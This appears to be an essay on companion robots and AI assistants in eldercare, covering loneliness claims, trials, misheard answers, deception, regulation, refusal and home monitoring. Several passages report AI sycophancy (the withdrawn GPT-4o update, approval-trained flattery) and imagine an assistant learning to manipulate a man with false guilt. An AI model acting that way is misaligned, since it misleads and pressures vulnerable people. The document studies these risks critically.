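*Experimentally Disentangling What's Beneficial About Elderspeak From What's Not* (Kemper and Harden, 1999) found that older listeners followed spoken directions better when the speaker used simpler grammar and added explanation. Very short sentences, slow speech and high pitch did not help. The over-familiar part of elderspeak may do harm. *Elderspeak Communication* (Williams, Herman and colleagues, 2009) analysed videos of staff caring for 20 nursing-home residents with dementia. The probability that a resident resisted care was 0.55 after elderspeak and 0.26 after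 normal adult talk. Staff chose how to speak and may have used elderspeak more in harder moments or tasks, which may explain part of this large difference.

The research described earlier on age stereotypes in language models covered stories, advice and persuasive messages, but did not measure elderspeak directly. A developer who compares a model's replies to users aged 34 and 84, as suggested earlier, can count pet names, uses of "we" for "you", unearned praise and missing details. She should also listen to the synthetic voice, because even a respectful sentence can be spoken in a tone used for small children.

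A list of banned words isn't enough, because it would rule out "Peanut", a name Elicati loves. A robot's appearance can also be patronising. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (LaRubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) cites interviews in which some older people found toy-like robots infantilising, although many praised a robotic dog. The safe default is ordinary adult speech, with endearments only for those who ask for them.

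### New York's 95 per cent

New York's Office for the Aging has given ElliQ robots to older residents since 2022. By mid-2024 it had handed out about 900, and the programme cost roughly $700,000 a year. Its best-known result, a figure of 95 per cent, has appeared in at least three forms.

| Where it appeared | What the 95 per cent describes |
|---|---|
| The state agency's director, quoted in 2023 | A 95 per cent reduction in loneliness |
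| A state report, quoted in 2024 | Users who call the robot helpful for loneliness and well-being |
| Intuition Robotics, quoted in 2026 | Participants who reported less loneliness |

The first version comes from WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023), the second from The Star and the third from a university press release. The versions differ greatly in meaning. If 95 per cent of users feel slightly less lonely, most of their loneliness may remain, whereas a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness would nearly eliminate it.

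Press coverage has also overstated the size of the sample. The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly* described the state's August 2023 report as based on 800 users. Nearly two months later, Fortune (2023) reported that just over 300 robots had been delivered. Broadbent and colleagues say that the result came from 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days, which excludes anyone who returned it in the first month.

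In their own paper, whose authors include the company's chief executive, 173 of the 278 users approached in 15 programmes answered a survey. Eighty per cent of them agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, and 56 per cent that it helped them connect with other people. Those who answered had used the robot on more days than those who did not. If every non-responder had disagreed about loneliness, the 80 per cent would fall to about 50. ElliQ also presented the survey, and some users may have been reluctant to tell a companion that it was no help.

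These results have no comparison group, so they cannot show what would have happened without the robot. An article in The Robot Report mentioned "randomized controls" in a study of ElliQ, but Broadbent and colleagues describe none and say that randomised trials are still needed. In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) was still recruiting people aged 65 and over for a study in which they will use ElliQ at home for about eight weeks. The study's lead researcher wants to know what doesn't fit into people's days as well as what helps, which may be more useful than another measure of satisfaction.

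### What controlled trials have found

Trials of other systems are less encouraging. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight randomised trials with 611 participants. Symptoms of depression fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than in the control groups, a small effect. Only three of the trials measured loneliness, and the plausible effects ranged from a huge benefit to considerable harm. The trials covered both companion robots and mental exercise programs, and the mental exercise programs gave more consistent results.

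*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025), a trial too recent for many reviews to include, found less loneliness among people given a small talking robot. It randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo to four weeks with the robot or without one. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82, and nearly all were women. On a scale from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it. This 3.1-point difference was smaller than the 7 points the researchers had planned the trial around and considered meaningful.

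But human operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote the robot's replies to participants. The trial is good evidence that a kind person answering through a machine can ease loneliness a little, but a care home can't infer from it what software would achieve alone.

### A week with a robot at home

The New York results don't cover people with dementia, because the programme screens them out. In *Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026), nine people with dementia, aged 59 to 98, each had a small robot at home for a week. The robot led them through daily sessions, meant to last half an hour, of cognitive stimulation therapy, an established treatment that uses pictures, sayings and discussion to exercise memory and language.

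Participants completed 31 sessions, which the researchers count as nearly half of the 63 planned. Some people did several in a day, so sessions took place on 26 of the 63 participant-days, or 41 per cent. Six of the nine participants completed at least two sessions that week. The researchers compare this favourably with an earlier trial of family-led therapy, in which 40 per cent of pairs kept up that rate, but it is easier to keep up sessions in the first week with a new robot than over months of routine use.

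Of the 37 missed days, ten were due to an absent caregiver, eight to technical faults, six to trouble with the tablet, six to other plans and only seven to lost interest. Henry, aged 98, completed no sessions because his children visited only occasionally. Esther laughed at the games and asked to keep the robot, but she could not make the swipe that unlocked the screen. Software that learned from use alone would have classed both as disliking the therapy.

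The participants disagreed about many of the features a designer might want to make the same for everyone. Ray, a retired geologist, remarked six times on the robot's American accent, which did not bother Esther. He found the tasks too easy, and she wanted harder ones. Gideon did not mind repeated questions, but his partner did. He enjoyed the famous faces, except for the politicians. Ray talked longest when the robot showed him places where he had lived, and once surprised his daughter by revealing that he used to ride a motorbike.

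Relatives did not always want what the participants wanted. Julia's partner said she would not have tried the robot on her own. Julia worried about her privacy and eventually stopped using it, but her family wanted to keep it longer. Ray's family also wanted to keep the robot longer, although he said his visitors already gave him enough company. A provider that considered only the relatives' requests would renew both contracts.

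### How a misheard answer becomes a preference

An earlier prototype of the same robot often failed to recognise what people said. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025), in *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, tested it with five people with dementia and three dementia professionals. Speech recognition failed on 4 to 37 per cent of the professionals' responses, and on 44 to 100 per cent of responses from the four people with dementia whose results the researchers could report.

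Some people spoke quietly or mumbled. Others paused to think, and the software treated the silence as the end of the answer. One 87-year-old man needed time to find his words, and the robot often carried on talking while he was trying to speak. It recognised none of his responses, although he was relaxed and kept trying to answer. The robot also compared answers with a fixed list, so it marked "Parliament" as a wrong answer for the Palace of Westminster. One woman answered six of 11 questions correctly but got credit for only four.

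Most failures came on the follow-up questions, which invited people to talk more freely. The answers to these questions reveal what someone likes, so if a companion learns from a misheard answer, it can change what it offers that person from then on.

Suppose software offers a woman music after lunch for ten days, and she wants it and says yes every time. The software misses half her answers and records them as refusals, leaving five acceptances and five refusals. If it drops any suggestion accepted less than 60 per cent of the time, it stops offering her music. Her neighbour, who speaks clearly and says yes seven times out of ten, still gets music. Because the software no longer asks her, she has no further chance to correct the mistake.

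The first remedy is to store "not heard" separately from "no". The robot can also wait longer, offer two large buttons, and read an answer back before storing it: "You'd like music after lunch. Is that right?" Akinrintoyo and Salomons gave the later robot a speech recogniser adapted to people with dementia. Better recognition will reduce the errors, but someone whose speech is fading will always be more likely to be misheard than a neighbour who speaks clearly, so staff should check her records before other residents'.

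### Approval, flattery and time spent

A companion that understands every word can still tell people only what they like to hear. Training on human approval encourages this, because raters tend to reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views, and that they sometimes preferred a persuasive, flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively agreeable. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

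An assistant that agrees too readily is a greater danger to someone with few other people to talk to. If a man says his daughter stays away because she is selfish, he may prefer a reply that agrees with him to one that asks when they last spoke. A friend might have challenged him, but after a month of agreement from the assistant he may be less willing to ring her.

The time an older person spends with a companion robot is also a poor guide to what he wants. According to New York's report, people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day for a total of 23 minutes, or less than a minute each time. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024) uses these figures to explain what a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness means. Broadbent and colleagues likewise describe measuring a user's "trust" by how often, regularly and deeply the person talks to the robot.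 A lonely person might talk to a robot in this way because nobody else is there.

WAMC's report describes Martha Lipham, who uses a wheelchair and lives in a senior housing complex. She liked the bingo nights there but skipped one to stay in and talk to the robot ElliQ, which she preferred to the other players. Judged by usage alone, that evening would count as a success, even though she spent less time with other people. It may have been one, since she is entitled to prefer a robot to bingo, but she also said that she found it hard to get outside the complex. Someone should ask whether she would go out more if the doors were easier to use and a friend came along.

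In its ethics code, the company acknowledges the problem and says that AI should strengthen human relationships and that ElliQ should create opportunities to see other people. A company could show that it keeps this promise by publishing how often users contacted friends and relatives before and after the robot arrived.

### Whether companion robots deceive people

Amanda and Noel Sharkey made an influential case against companion robots in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020). The Altamont Enterprise quotes them as saying that a robot's appearance and behaviour can create an "illusion of sentience or cognition". They argue that such deception is wrong when it causes harm, even if nobody meant it to benefit the deceiver. People with dementia may become attached to something that cannot care about them. Families may also visit less because they think the robot has met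 a parent's need for company.

ElliQ's makers try to avoid misleading users by being open that it is a machine. Its code forbids it to pose as human, and chief executive Dor Skuler told WAMC that it might respond to "I love you" by joking that its processor is overheating. He also said that it is "not your friend". Yet ElliQ told Elicati that they were friends, and when a Californian user thanked it for being her friend, it thanked her for the same. A person can know that she is talking to a machine and still have a false idea of what it feels. Lipham, for example, was fairly sure that ElliQ loved her back.

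Defenders can reply that the comfort is real whatever its source. Elicati wondered whether she would have got through her first months of widowhood without the robot. Adults cry at films and talk to photographs of the dead, and we don't usually think they need protecting. An informed person who chooses a pretend friend is using her autonomy, and taking that friend away for the sake of truth would be hard paternalism.

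This reply works for people who understand the choice. It is weaker for someone who keeps forgetting that the robot is a machine, even after reminders. But dementia does not always cause that confusion. Ray, for example, said of his robot, "It can't think...it's a machine". Staff therefore have to find out what each resident believes and whether the belief harms her. If she enjoys chatting to a robot cat and sometimes takes it for a real one, correcting her each time would upset her for little gain. But if she refuses lunch with her sister because the cat would be lonely, the belief is harming her and staff should step in.

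When a resident asks whether a companion robot is real, the answer should be truthful and gentle. The Sharkeys' worry that families may visit less once a robot arrives calls for a different safeguard. The home can record human visits and treat a drop as a warning.

### Rules on companion AI

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It could well cover a companion that exploits a confused man's fear of being alone until he gives up his savings, but probably not one that merely flatters him.

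Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act's preamble adds that providers should take account of users who are vulnerable because of age or disability. A single notice on the day of installation is unlikely to be enough for a person with dementia.

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to tell users that they are not talking to a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours in a long one. The three-hour rule suits a teenager who uses a chatbot all evening, but it would rarely affect an ElliQ user whose conversations total 23 minutes a day. California's law, in force since January 2026,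 imposes similar duties and adds protections for children, but has no equivalent protections for older people.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would require providers to encourage older users to name an emergency contact. Providers also could not offer older users a simulation of a relative. The final rules may differ from the draft. The proposed ban would stop a company from selling a confused man daily calls from a simulated son, but it would also stop a clear-headed widow from having her husband's voice read her the news. She might reasonably ask why a 40-year-old woman could have this when she could not.

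## Reminders, persuasion and the right to refuse

Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia, shares an apartment in New Hampshire with his wife Brenda and a wheeled robot called Robbie. ABC News reports that the robot asks whether he wants to exercise and tells him to answer yes or no. When he says yes, it plays a workout video on its screen. Robbie also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water, and helps the couple with medication reminders. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the robot, a Stretch 4. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair and looks after Brian, had written to a professor there because the couple could not find enough home care workers.

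If Brian says no, a robot like Robbie could respond in at least six ways. The examples in the table are invented and concern a tablet, because the last two responses are most tempting when someone refuses one.

| Response | Example | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The robot says "All right" and leaves | He understands what he is refusing, or little depends on it |
| Ask again later | It returns after half an hour | He may feel differently by then, and he has not told it to stop |
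| Give a reason | "This one prevents seizures" | He may not know or remember a fact that matters to him |
| Persuade | "You wanted to be well for Saturday's concert" | The appeal is honest and rests on something he cares about |
| Tell someone | It sends Brenda a message | He agreed to this in advance, or he is in serious danger and may not understand it |
| Act anyway | It prompts a carer to hide the tablet in his yoghurt | He cannot make the decision, the danger is serious and nothing milder would work |

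Each response usually takes more of the decision away from Brian than the one before. A robot should not move to the next one just because he keeps saying no. If he hears the reason and still refuses, his refusal is better informed than it was, which counts in favour of accepting it. Repetition can also turn a mild response into pressure. Asking once after lunch is harmless, but asking every ten minutes all afternoon may wear him down until he agrees.

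Notifying a caregiver brings in someone who can do more than the robot can. The companion robot ElliQ, for example, can keep track of medication and notify a caregiver if its user is not feeling well, according to Berlinger and colleagues. A robot should normally tell the user first ("I'm going to tell Brenda that you haven't taken it"), so that the user can object or explain.

Acting against a person's refusal needs the strongest justification. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act allows a person who lacks capacity to be restrained only if this is necessary to prevent harm to them and proportionate to how likely and serious the harm is. But some machines override requests in ways few people would mind. If a woman forgets that she has taken her evening tablets and asks the dispenser for more, it should stay shut and show her when she took them.

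### A robot that learned from ethicists

Computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built what they believed was the first robot to act on an explicit ethical principle, and described it in *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010). The robot, a small humanoid called Nao, could carry medicine to a patient, remind the patient to take it, and email an overseer, typically a doctor, if the patient refused.

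The Andersons started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty outweighs them. They gave the robot duties to prevent harm, to do the patient good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each possible action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a severe violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

The scores alone do not determine what to do when duties conflict, so the Andersons had a program learn this from cases on which they thought ethicists agreed. In these cases, a patient rejects a recommended treatment, and a health worker can either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons gave the program the right answers to four of the 18 possible cases, and the rule it found also gave the answers they expected in the other 14. For the robot, they treated emailing the overseer as equivalent to trying again.

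In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) quote a rule for when a health worker should challenge a refusal, and criticise the method behind it. Under the rule, the worker should do so if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate, even slightly, the duty to prevent harm or severely violate the duty to do good.

Two refusals show how this works. In the first, a patient refuses a painkiller, which AZoRobotics gives as an example of a drug over which the robot would back off. The scores are those Hooker and Kim use for a drug that makes a patient slightly more comfortable. In the second, a patient refuses a drug that prevents seizures, and the scores are invented. Suppose the doctor has told the robot that the harm from missing this drug grows by half a point an hour, reaching 2 points (considerable harm) after four hours. The table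 shows the scores after two hours, with the benefit left at 0 for simplicity.

| Refused drug | Action | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | Email the doctor | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Painkiller | Do not email | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Painkiller | Difference | 0 | +2 | −4 |
| Seizure drug | Email the doctor | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Seizure drug | Do not email | −1 | 0 | +2 |
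| Seizure drug | Difference | +2 | 0 | −4 |

Accepting the refusal of the painkiller does no harm, and the lost benefit is only a mild violation, so the robot does not email the doctor. Accepting the refusal of the seizure drug violates the duty to prevent harm, so the robot emails the doctor, provided that the refusal is not fully autonomous. The differences add up to −2 in both cases, so a robot that totalled the points would treat the two refusals alike. The learned rule separates them because any harm can justify a challenge, but a loss of benefit must be severe to justify one.

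The version of the rule in Scientific American omits the condition about autonomy, so the robot challenges any refusal that would lead to harm or a severe loss of welfare. This omission changes the rule from a form of soft paternalism to hard paternalism. The article may have simplified the rule, but the robot could not have applied the condition. The overseer entered five facts: when to take the drug, the greatest harm and the greatest benefit at stake, how long the harm would take to occur, and how long the benefit would take to disappear. The robot had no record of why the patient refused, and the Andersons assumed that the patient was a competent adult. The robot would therefore report a man who knows that he may have a seizure but refuses the drug because it makes him too drowsy to read.

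Anderson and Anderson (2017) later gave an eldercare robot seven duties, including keeping its battery charged and preventing the person from staying immobile for too long. In their example, a reminder doesn't lower the autonomy score, a warning lowers it by one point and notifying somebody lowers it by two. That may well be right for a first reminder, but the Andersons accepted in their earlier article that reminding a patient too often violates autonomy, so a fifth reminder within an hour should have a worse score.

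### Whose values the robot applies

The right answers came from a book on surrogate decisions by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the Andersons assumed that other bioethicists agreed with them. The rule's success on the 14 remaining cases therefore shows that it is consistent with the bioethicists' outlook, but not that patients share that outlook.

The doctor's numbers also reflect value judgments. Suppose a woman with heart failure skips her water tablet, which sends her to the toilet every half-hour, so that she can sit through her grandson's wedding. Her doctor can enter the harm of a missed dose but not how much the wedding matters to her, so the robot would give her refusal the same autonomy score as a refusal by someone who was merely annoyed at the interruption.

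Hooker and Kim object to relying on ethicists' intuitions at all. They argue that an intuition is not an argument, that irrelevant details of a case can sway it, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence for the last point is indirect, because the research they cite examines whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs. Their objection about disagreement is stronger. The Andersons would not let machines decide alone where ethicists disagree, but doing nothing is also a decision, because it lets the person's refusal stand.

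Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) are more hopeful about consensus, suggesting that people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. A poll reported in Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* suggests that this agreement has limits, since answers to the title question depended on who owned the robot. People may therefore expect a robot they have bought to obey them but accept more restrictions from one that belongs to a hospital, so a resident should at least know who owns the robot she uses.

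Hooker and Kim also dispute how the Andersons count autonomy. A fixed score of −2 works only when the patient is the only person who benefits. If a care home counted the quiet night that 20 neighbours would enjoy after a resident took her sedative, their combined benefit could outweigh her refusal. To prevent this, the home would have to raise the score for autonomy whenever more people stood to gain, even though their number doesn't change her right to refuse.

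Under their own account of autonomy, emailing the doctor is not in itself a violation. The email would have to interfere with something the patient plans to do, and wishing that the doctor didn't know is only a preference. If the email led the institution to withdraw privileges, it would violate autonomy unless the patient had consented beforehand, understood the consequences and had a realistic alternative.

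This view of autonomy seems too narrow for daily care. The woman described earlier, who hid from her son that she had help in the mornings, wanted to control what he knew. Telling him would have overridden her choice even if he did nothing about it. But asking for consent in advance is a good safeguard on either view of autonomy.

### Where people draw the line

Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, asked 34 Americans how far an AI agent should go. Sixteen were older people who considered themselves healthy. The other 18 were nine pairs, each a family caregiver and an older person who reported memory problems. Most came from senior centres in low-income neighbourhoods.

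A researcher read short illustrated stories aloud and asked listeners about each. In one, a woman tells her son that stopping at a green light was a one-off, and a bot interrupts to mention two more driving errors. In another, a man who has wandered off before tries to go out while his wife is shopping, and a bot locks the door and alerts her.

Healthy participants generally wanted an agent that stayed in the background and did only what they told it. Participants with memory problems were more willing to let it take the initiative. One 69-year-old man said that if he often made mistakes such as overspending, "my children need to know". A 70-year-old woman wanted her legal papers to give the agent a role in making sure others followed her wishes once she could no longer speak for herself. Caregivers felt responsible for what happened and wanted the final say. An agent could not fully satisfy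 both this woman and a caregiver who disagreed with her earlier wishes.

Even people who welcomed help worried about what an agent might reveal. A 71-year-old woman with memory problems feared that her children could ask the bot about her driving and that it would "rat you out". Yet an agent's lack of family ties could be an advantage. A 73-year-old participant described her mother-in-law, aged 92, who had knocked about four mirrors off her car and stopped driving only when a mechanic refused to inspect it. The participant thought her mother-in-law might have accepted advice from an agent because it was "like a stranger".

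Participants reacted to stories rather than a working agent, and the two groups heard different versions, one with healthy characters and the other with characters who had memory problems. Seven of the 16 "healthy" participants also reported memory problems on a questionnaire, and only one person in the study had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. The study therefore cannot show that people want more intervention as their memory declines, which would require following the same people for years. It does give designers a reason not to assume that healthy older people share the preferences of those who already have difficulties.

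*Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* (Singh and Martin-Hammond, 2026) describes workshops with six family caregivers and three older people who received care. The caregivers did not want an assistant to be too assertive. One imagined it demanding that someone drink a gallon of water a day, when a caregiver may struggle to get that person to drink even eight ounces.

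A US gallon is 16 times eight ounces, so a person who drinks only eight ounces a day would miss a one-gallon target every day. An assistant programmed to reach that target would have to nag her from morning to night. One extra cup of something she likes would be a more useful goal. Her doctor should check even that, because some people with heart or kidney disease need to limit what they drink.

Caregivers ranked persuading older people to accept help among the four most important uses of a voice assistant. The older people prioritized quick information and emotional support, and one wanted a "kill switch" in case the assistant went too far. With only three older participants, the difference may be due to chance, but it makes sense because caregivers have to deal with refusals. A company that designs mainly for caregivers may therefore make its assistant more persuasive than older users want.

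### Whether software can recognise an informed refusal

Some philosophers have asked whether software can be paternalistic, since it has no intentions and no beliefs about anyone's good. *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps* (Kühler, 2021) argues that goal-directed behaviour is enough. An app can pursue a built-in measure of health and steer its user towards it without consent, much as a paternalistic person would.

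Kühler argues that people who give general consent by installing an app do not consent to every specific way it influences them. Suppose an app stops suggesting certain foods because it has calculated that they are bad for the user, but does not notify her. She cannot have agreed to something she knows nothing about. Kühler compares the app to a friend whom you asked for advice but who hides good options because he thinks they would not benefit you. Similarly, even if Brian is happy to have Robbie at home, he has not agreed to every tactic Robbie might use to get him off the sofa.

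Hofmann (2026) points out in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* that this kind of paternalism has no obvious "pater", or father, whom the user could question or hold to account. It can also be hard to tell whether a restriction serves the user or the company that supplies the software.

Kühler and Hofmann disagree about whether software can practise soft paternalism, which requires telling an uninformed choice from an informed one. Kühler finds it hard to imagine how a health app could check that its user's choice is autonomous enough. Hofmann replies that software can explain the options and check whether the person has understood the main points. For instance, an assistant could ask, "What might happen if you skip this tablet?"

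Hofmann is right that software can test understanding, but Hofmann's definition of autonomy also requires competence to decide and voluntariness. A man may correctly describe the risk of a seizure and still refuse because he believes someone has poisoned the tablets, or because his son has told him not to take them. A wrong answer is also weak evidence of misunderstanding if speech recognition often fails for people with dementia, as it did in the trials described earlier.

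Such a test is also unfair if only people who refuse have to take it. A woman who takes every pill the machine dispenses may understand less than a neighbour who refuses, but nobody tests her. Software can reasonably check for a likely mistake, correct it, and refer a serious refusal to a person if the confusion remains. It should not discount a refusal because of a failed quiz, since the law presumes that adults have capacity.

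### When a nudge becomes manipulation

A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them. Putting a glass of water beside Brian's chair is a nudge, and so is suggesting exercise before his favourite programme instead of during it. Nudging people for their own good is called libertarian paternalism. Its defenders argue that options have to be presented in some way. A robot has to ask its question at some moment and in some words, so it may as well choose ones that help.

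This is a good defence of the glass of water, but software can continually adjust its nudges to one person. Hofmann cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who calls this a "hypernudge". If a developer trained an assistant to get Brian to drink more water, it might try 20 phrases and settle on telling him that Brenda is worried, because that works best. It would then tell him so every day, whether or not she was worried, even though nobody had chosen to use guilt.

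*Optimization of what?*, an article on commercial health apps, argues that the conditions that allow such apps to empower people largely overlap with those that allow them to manipulate people. For example, an assistant that detects when a man feels lonely could use that information to suggest ringing a friend or to time a request for when he is least likely to refuse. Withholding the information would prevent both uses, so a designer has to restrict the assistant's tactics instead.

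Persuasive tactics are hard to restrict when a language model writes the reminders. SciBiome's *New paper*, which announces a case study of language models in clinical trial recruitment, warns that the models' tone and framing are hard to predict and control. For medication reminders, a short list of approved sentences may therefore be safer than free conversation. Residents could help write the list and strike out any sentence that makes them feel guilty or childish.

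One practical test is whether the person would still accept the tactic after hearing it explained. Most people would not mind learning that someone put the water within reach so that they would notice it. A harder case came up in Singh and Martin-Hammond's workshops, where one caregiver imagined Harrison Ford telling older people that it was fine to wear incontinence pads, and the group discussed imitating a trusted voice. If the actor had really recorded the message, it would be an ordinary celebrity endorsement. An imitation that the listener believes is real is a deception, and it works only until she finds out. Another suggestion was to have a synthetic version of the caregiver's voice read scripture at bedtime, which could pass the test if the listener knew the voice was synthetic and enjoyed it.

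### Forgetting is not refusing

The best argument for intervention is that people often miss meals and tablets they have not refused. A woman who wants to take her tablets but forgets is not exercising her autonomy when she misses a dose. A reminder helps her do what she has already decided to do, and an assistant that withheld it to protect her independence would be failing her.

Even a person who says "no" may be refusing something other than what was offered. Suppose an assistant offers a man lunch and he replies, "No thanks, I've just eaten," but he last ate at seven in the morning. He thinks he is refusing a second lunch. The assistant can tell him that his sandwich is still in the fridge and suggest that he look. If he looks and then says he isn't hungry, he has refused the lunch he was offered.

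A series of such refusals can do serious harm. A man who turns down one lunch loses little, but if he turns down most meals for a week, someone should find out whether he has toothache, depression or a dislike of the new cook. An assistant that treated each refusal separately would miss the pattern. The assistant is justified in telling someone because a person can investigate the cause, whereas a robot that only asks yes-or-no questions cannot.

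As with fall alerts, people can decide in advance how reminders should work. A woman with early memory problems might ask for two reminders, followed by a message to her sister but never to her son. These instructions should not bind her completely. If she later decides against taking a pill and understands what it is for, the plan should change, because she has the same right as any adult to change her mind.

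### Accepting risk

In 1972 Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, wrote about the "dignity of risk". He argued that protecting people from every danger deprives them of ordinary experience and treats them as less than full adults. Hofmann quotes a similar warning that AI systems built to avoid harm at all costs "implicitly deny the moral legitimacy of voluntary risk-taking".

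Suppose a man of 86 has trouble swallowing after a stroke. His care home gives him thickened drinks, because thin liquids could enter his lungs and cause pneumonia. He finds thickened coffee disgusting and wants an ordinary cup each morning. He understands that it could kill him, and says he would rather have a shorter life with ordinary coffee. A system that scores only medical harm and benefit will keep recommending the thickened drink, because it doesn't count his pleasure.

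The home may reasonably worry about being blamed if he becomes ill, and staff may find it distressing to serve the coffee. They can reduce the risk without overruling him, for instance by asking a speech therapist to advise on posture and smaller sips. They should record what he understood, why he chose as he did, and when they will ask him again. Wanting coffee is in character for a man who has drunk it all his life, but a sudden indifference to danger would call for more inquiry because it could be a symptom of depression.

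If a man has accepted the risk of pneumonia so that he can enjoy his coffee, the assistant needs a setting for "no, and stop asking". Warning him every morning would spoil that pleasure. The setting should apply only to the coffee, because he hasn't said he wants to skip his tablets or lunch.

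## Monitoring at home

A person can say she doesn't want a reminder, but she has less chance to object to a motion sensor, which records her movements even when she isn't thinking about it. Home monitoring has to infer how she is doing from her behavior, which can change for many reasons, including her own choice.

### From movement to alert

A monitoring system typically compares a person's recent behaviour with their usual pattern. Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026), in *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place*, tested one with 48 low-income Americans aged 54 to 94. Nearly all lived alone, and most took part for six months. Six sensors in each home registered motion and changes in temperature, humidity and light. Software condensed 37 million readings into 1.2 million events, such as time spent in the kitchen, and compared these with each person's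 earlier routine. If the difference passed a threshold, such as 48 hours without using the front door, the system sent an alert.

Fritz and colleagues wrote these rules themselves, with help from community partners, but other systems learn the routine automatically. Sensara, a commercial product described in *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia*, uses eight sensors and sets its baseline after two weeks. Those weeks may not be typical. If a woman's sister is staying with her at the time, the software may count the sister's trips to the kitchen as part of the routine and raise an alert when the sister goes home.

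Each kind of sensor leaves something open that a carer would want to know.

| Sensor | What it registers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Motion or door sensor | Movement in a room, or an opened door | Who moved, and why |
| Pressure mat | Someone leaving a bed or chair | Whether she needs help |
| Microphone | Sounds, possibly including speech | Whether a crash was a fall or a dropped pan |
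| Wearable | Pulse, steps or a sudden drop | What happens after she takes it off |
| Camera | Posture, activity and visitors | Whether she wanted to be doing what it shows |

### When a late night looks like decline

Suppose a woman of 82 has always gone to bed at ten. In November she starts staying up until two to listen to cricket from Australia. The sensors register an empty bed, movement in the living room and a late breakfast. *Gerontechnology*, an earlier study of such systems, explains that a carer might interpret repeated absences from bed at night as more trips to the toilet, wandering that could indicate a change in cognition, or a fall. These are all health problems, and they leave out the possibility that she chose to stay up.

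The mistake can also change her behaviour. If each late night prompts a worried call from her daughter, she may give up the cricket to avoid the fuss. The software would then record a return to normal, and her daughter might conclude that the monitoring had worked.

Asking the person can usually clear up the confusion. When Fritz and colleagues' system flagged a restless night, a community health worker could ring to ask when the person had gone to bed and what she thought had disturbed her sleep. The software also needs to be able to use her answer, for example by accepting two o'clock as her new bedtime. One of the 48 participants complained, "my pattern is different from others, and the system was not getting it". A lasting change is still worth one conversation, because the person may be staying up late with pain that she hasn't mentioned.

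Monitoring can also let people who like being up at night do so undisturbed. In *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes*, care staff said that some residents liked to walk about their rooms at night. If the camera showed that all was well, staff did not go in.

### Why most alarms can be false

Because falls are rare, most of a fall detector's alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate. In an invented example, a person falls on 1 day in 200, and the detector catches 95 per cent of falls but also sounds on 2 per cent of the days without one. Over 20,000 days, it would catch 95 of 100 falls and raise 398 false alarms, so about 81 per cent of its alarms would be false.

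| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a fall | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Days without a fall | 398 | 19,502 | 19,900 |

Of the 493 alarms, 95, or about 19 per cent, are correct. In a care home with 40 such residents, staff would respond to roughly one alarm a day and find a fall about one time in five. The invented rate of falls is realistic for that setting, because *Robots in Nursing Homes* gives an average of 1.7 falls per resident per year, or one every 215 days.

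For someone who falls once every two years, only 6 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For the first group, catching every fall would raise the share of correct alarms only from 19 to 20 per cent, whereas halving the false alarms would raise it to 32 per cent. However, lowering the detector's sensitivity to reduce false alarms usually causes it to miss more falls.

*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a review of research in hospitals and long-term care, found that detectors caught anywhere from 19 to 100 per cent of falls. Pressure sensors often caught more than 90 per cent but had false-positive rates of 30 to 40 per cent. The review found no consistent reduction in falls or injuries, which is unsurprising because these devices mostly respond after someone has fallen.

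Alerts about routines have a similar problem. Fritz and colleagues' system sent 4,719 alerts, or about four per person per week, and 93 per cent required no action. Not all of these were false, since someone may have slept badly without needing help. Participants answered fewer than 2 per cent of the emails and 8 per cent of the follow-up texts, but responded to phone calls much more often. One ignored alerts after deciding that the system had misread her movements. Another wrongly took the absence of an alert as a sign that she was well, despite her recent symptoms.

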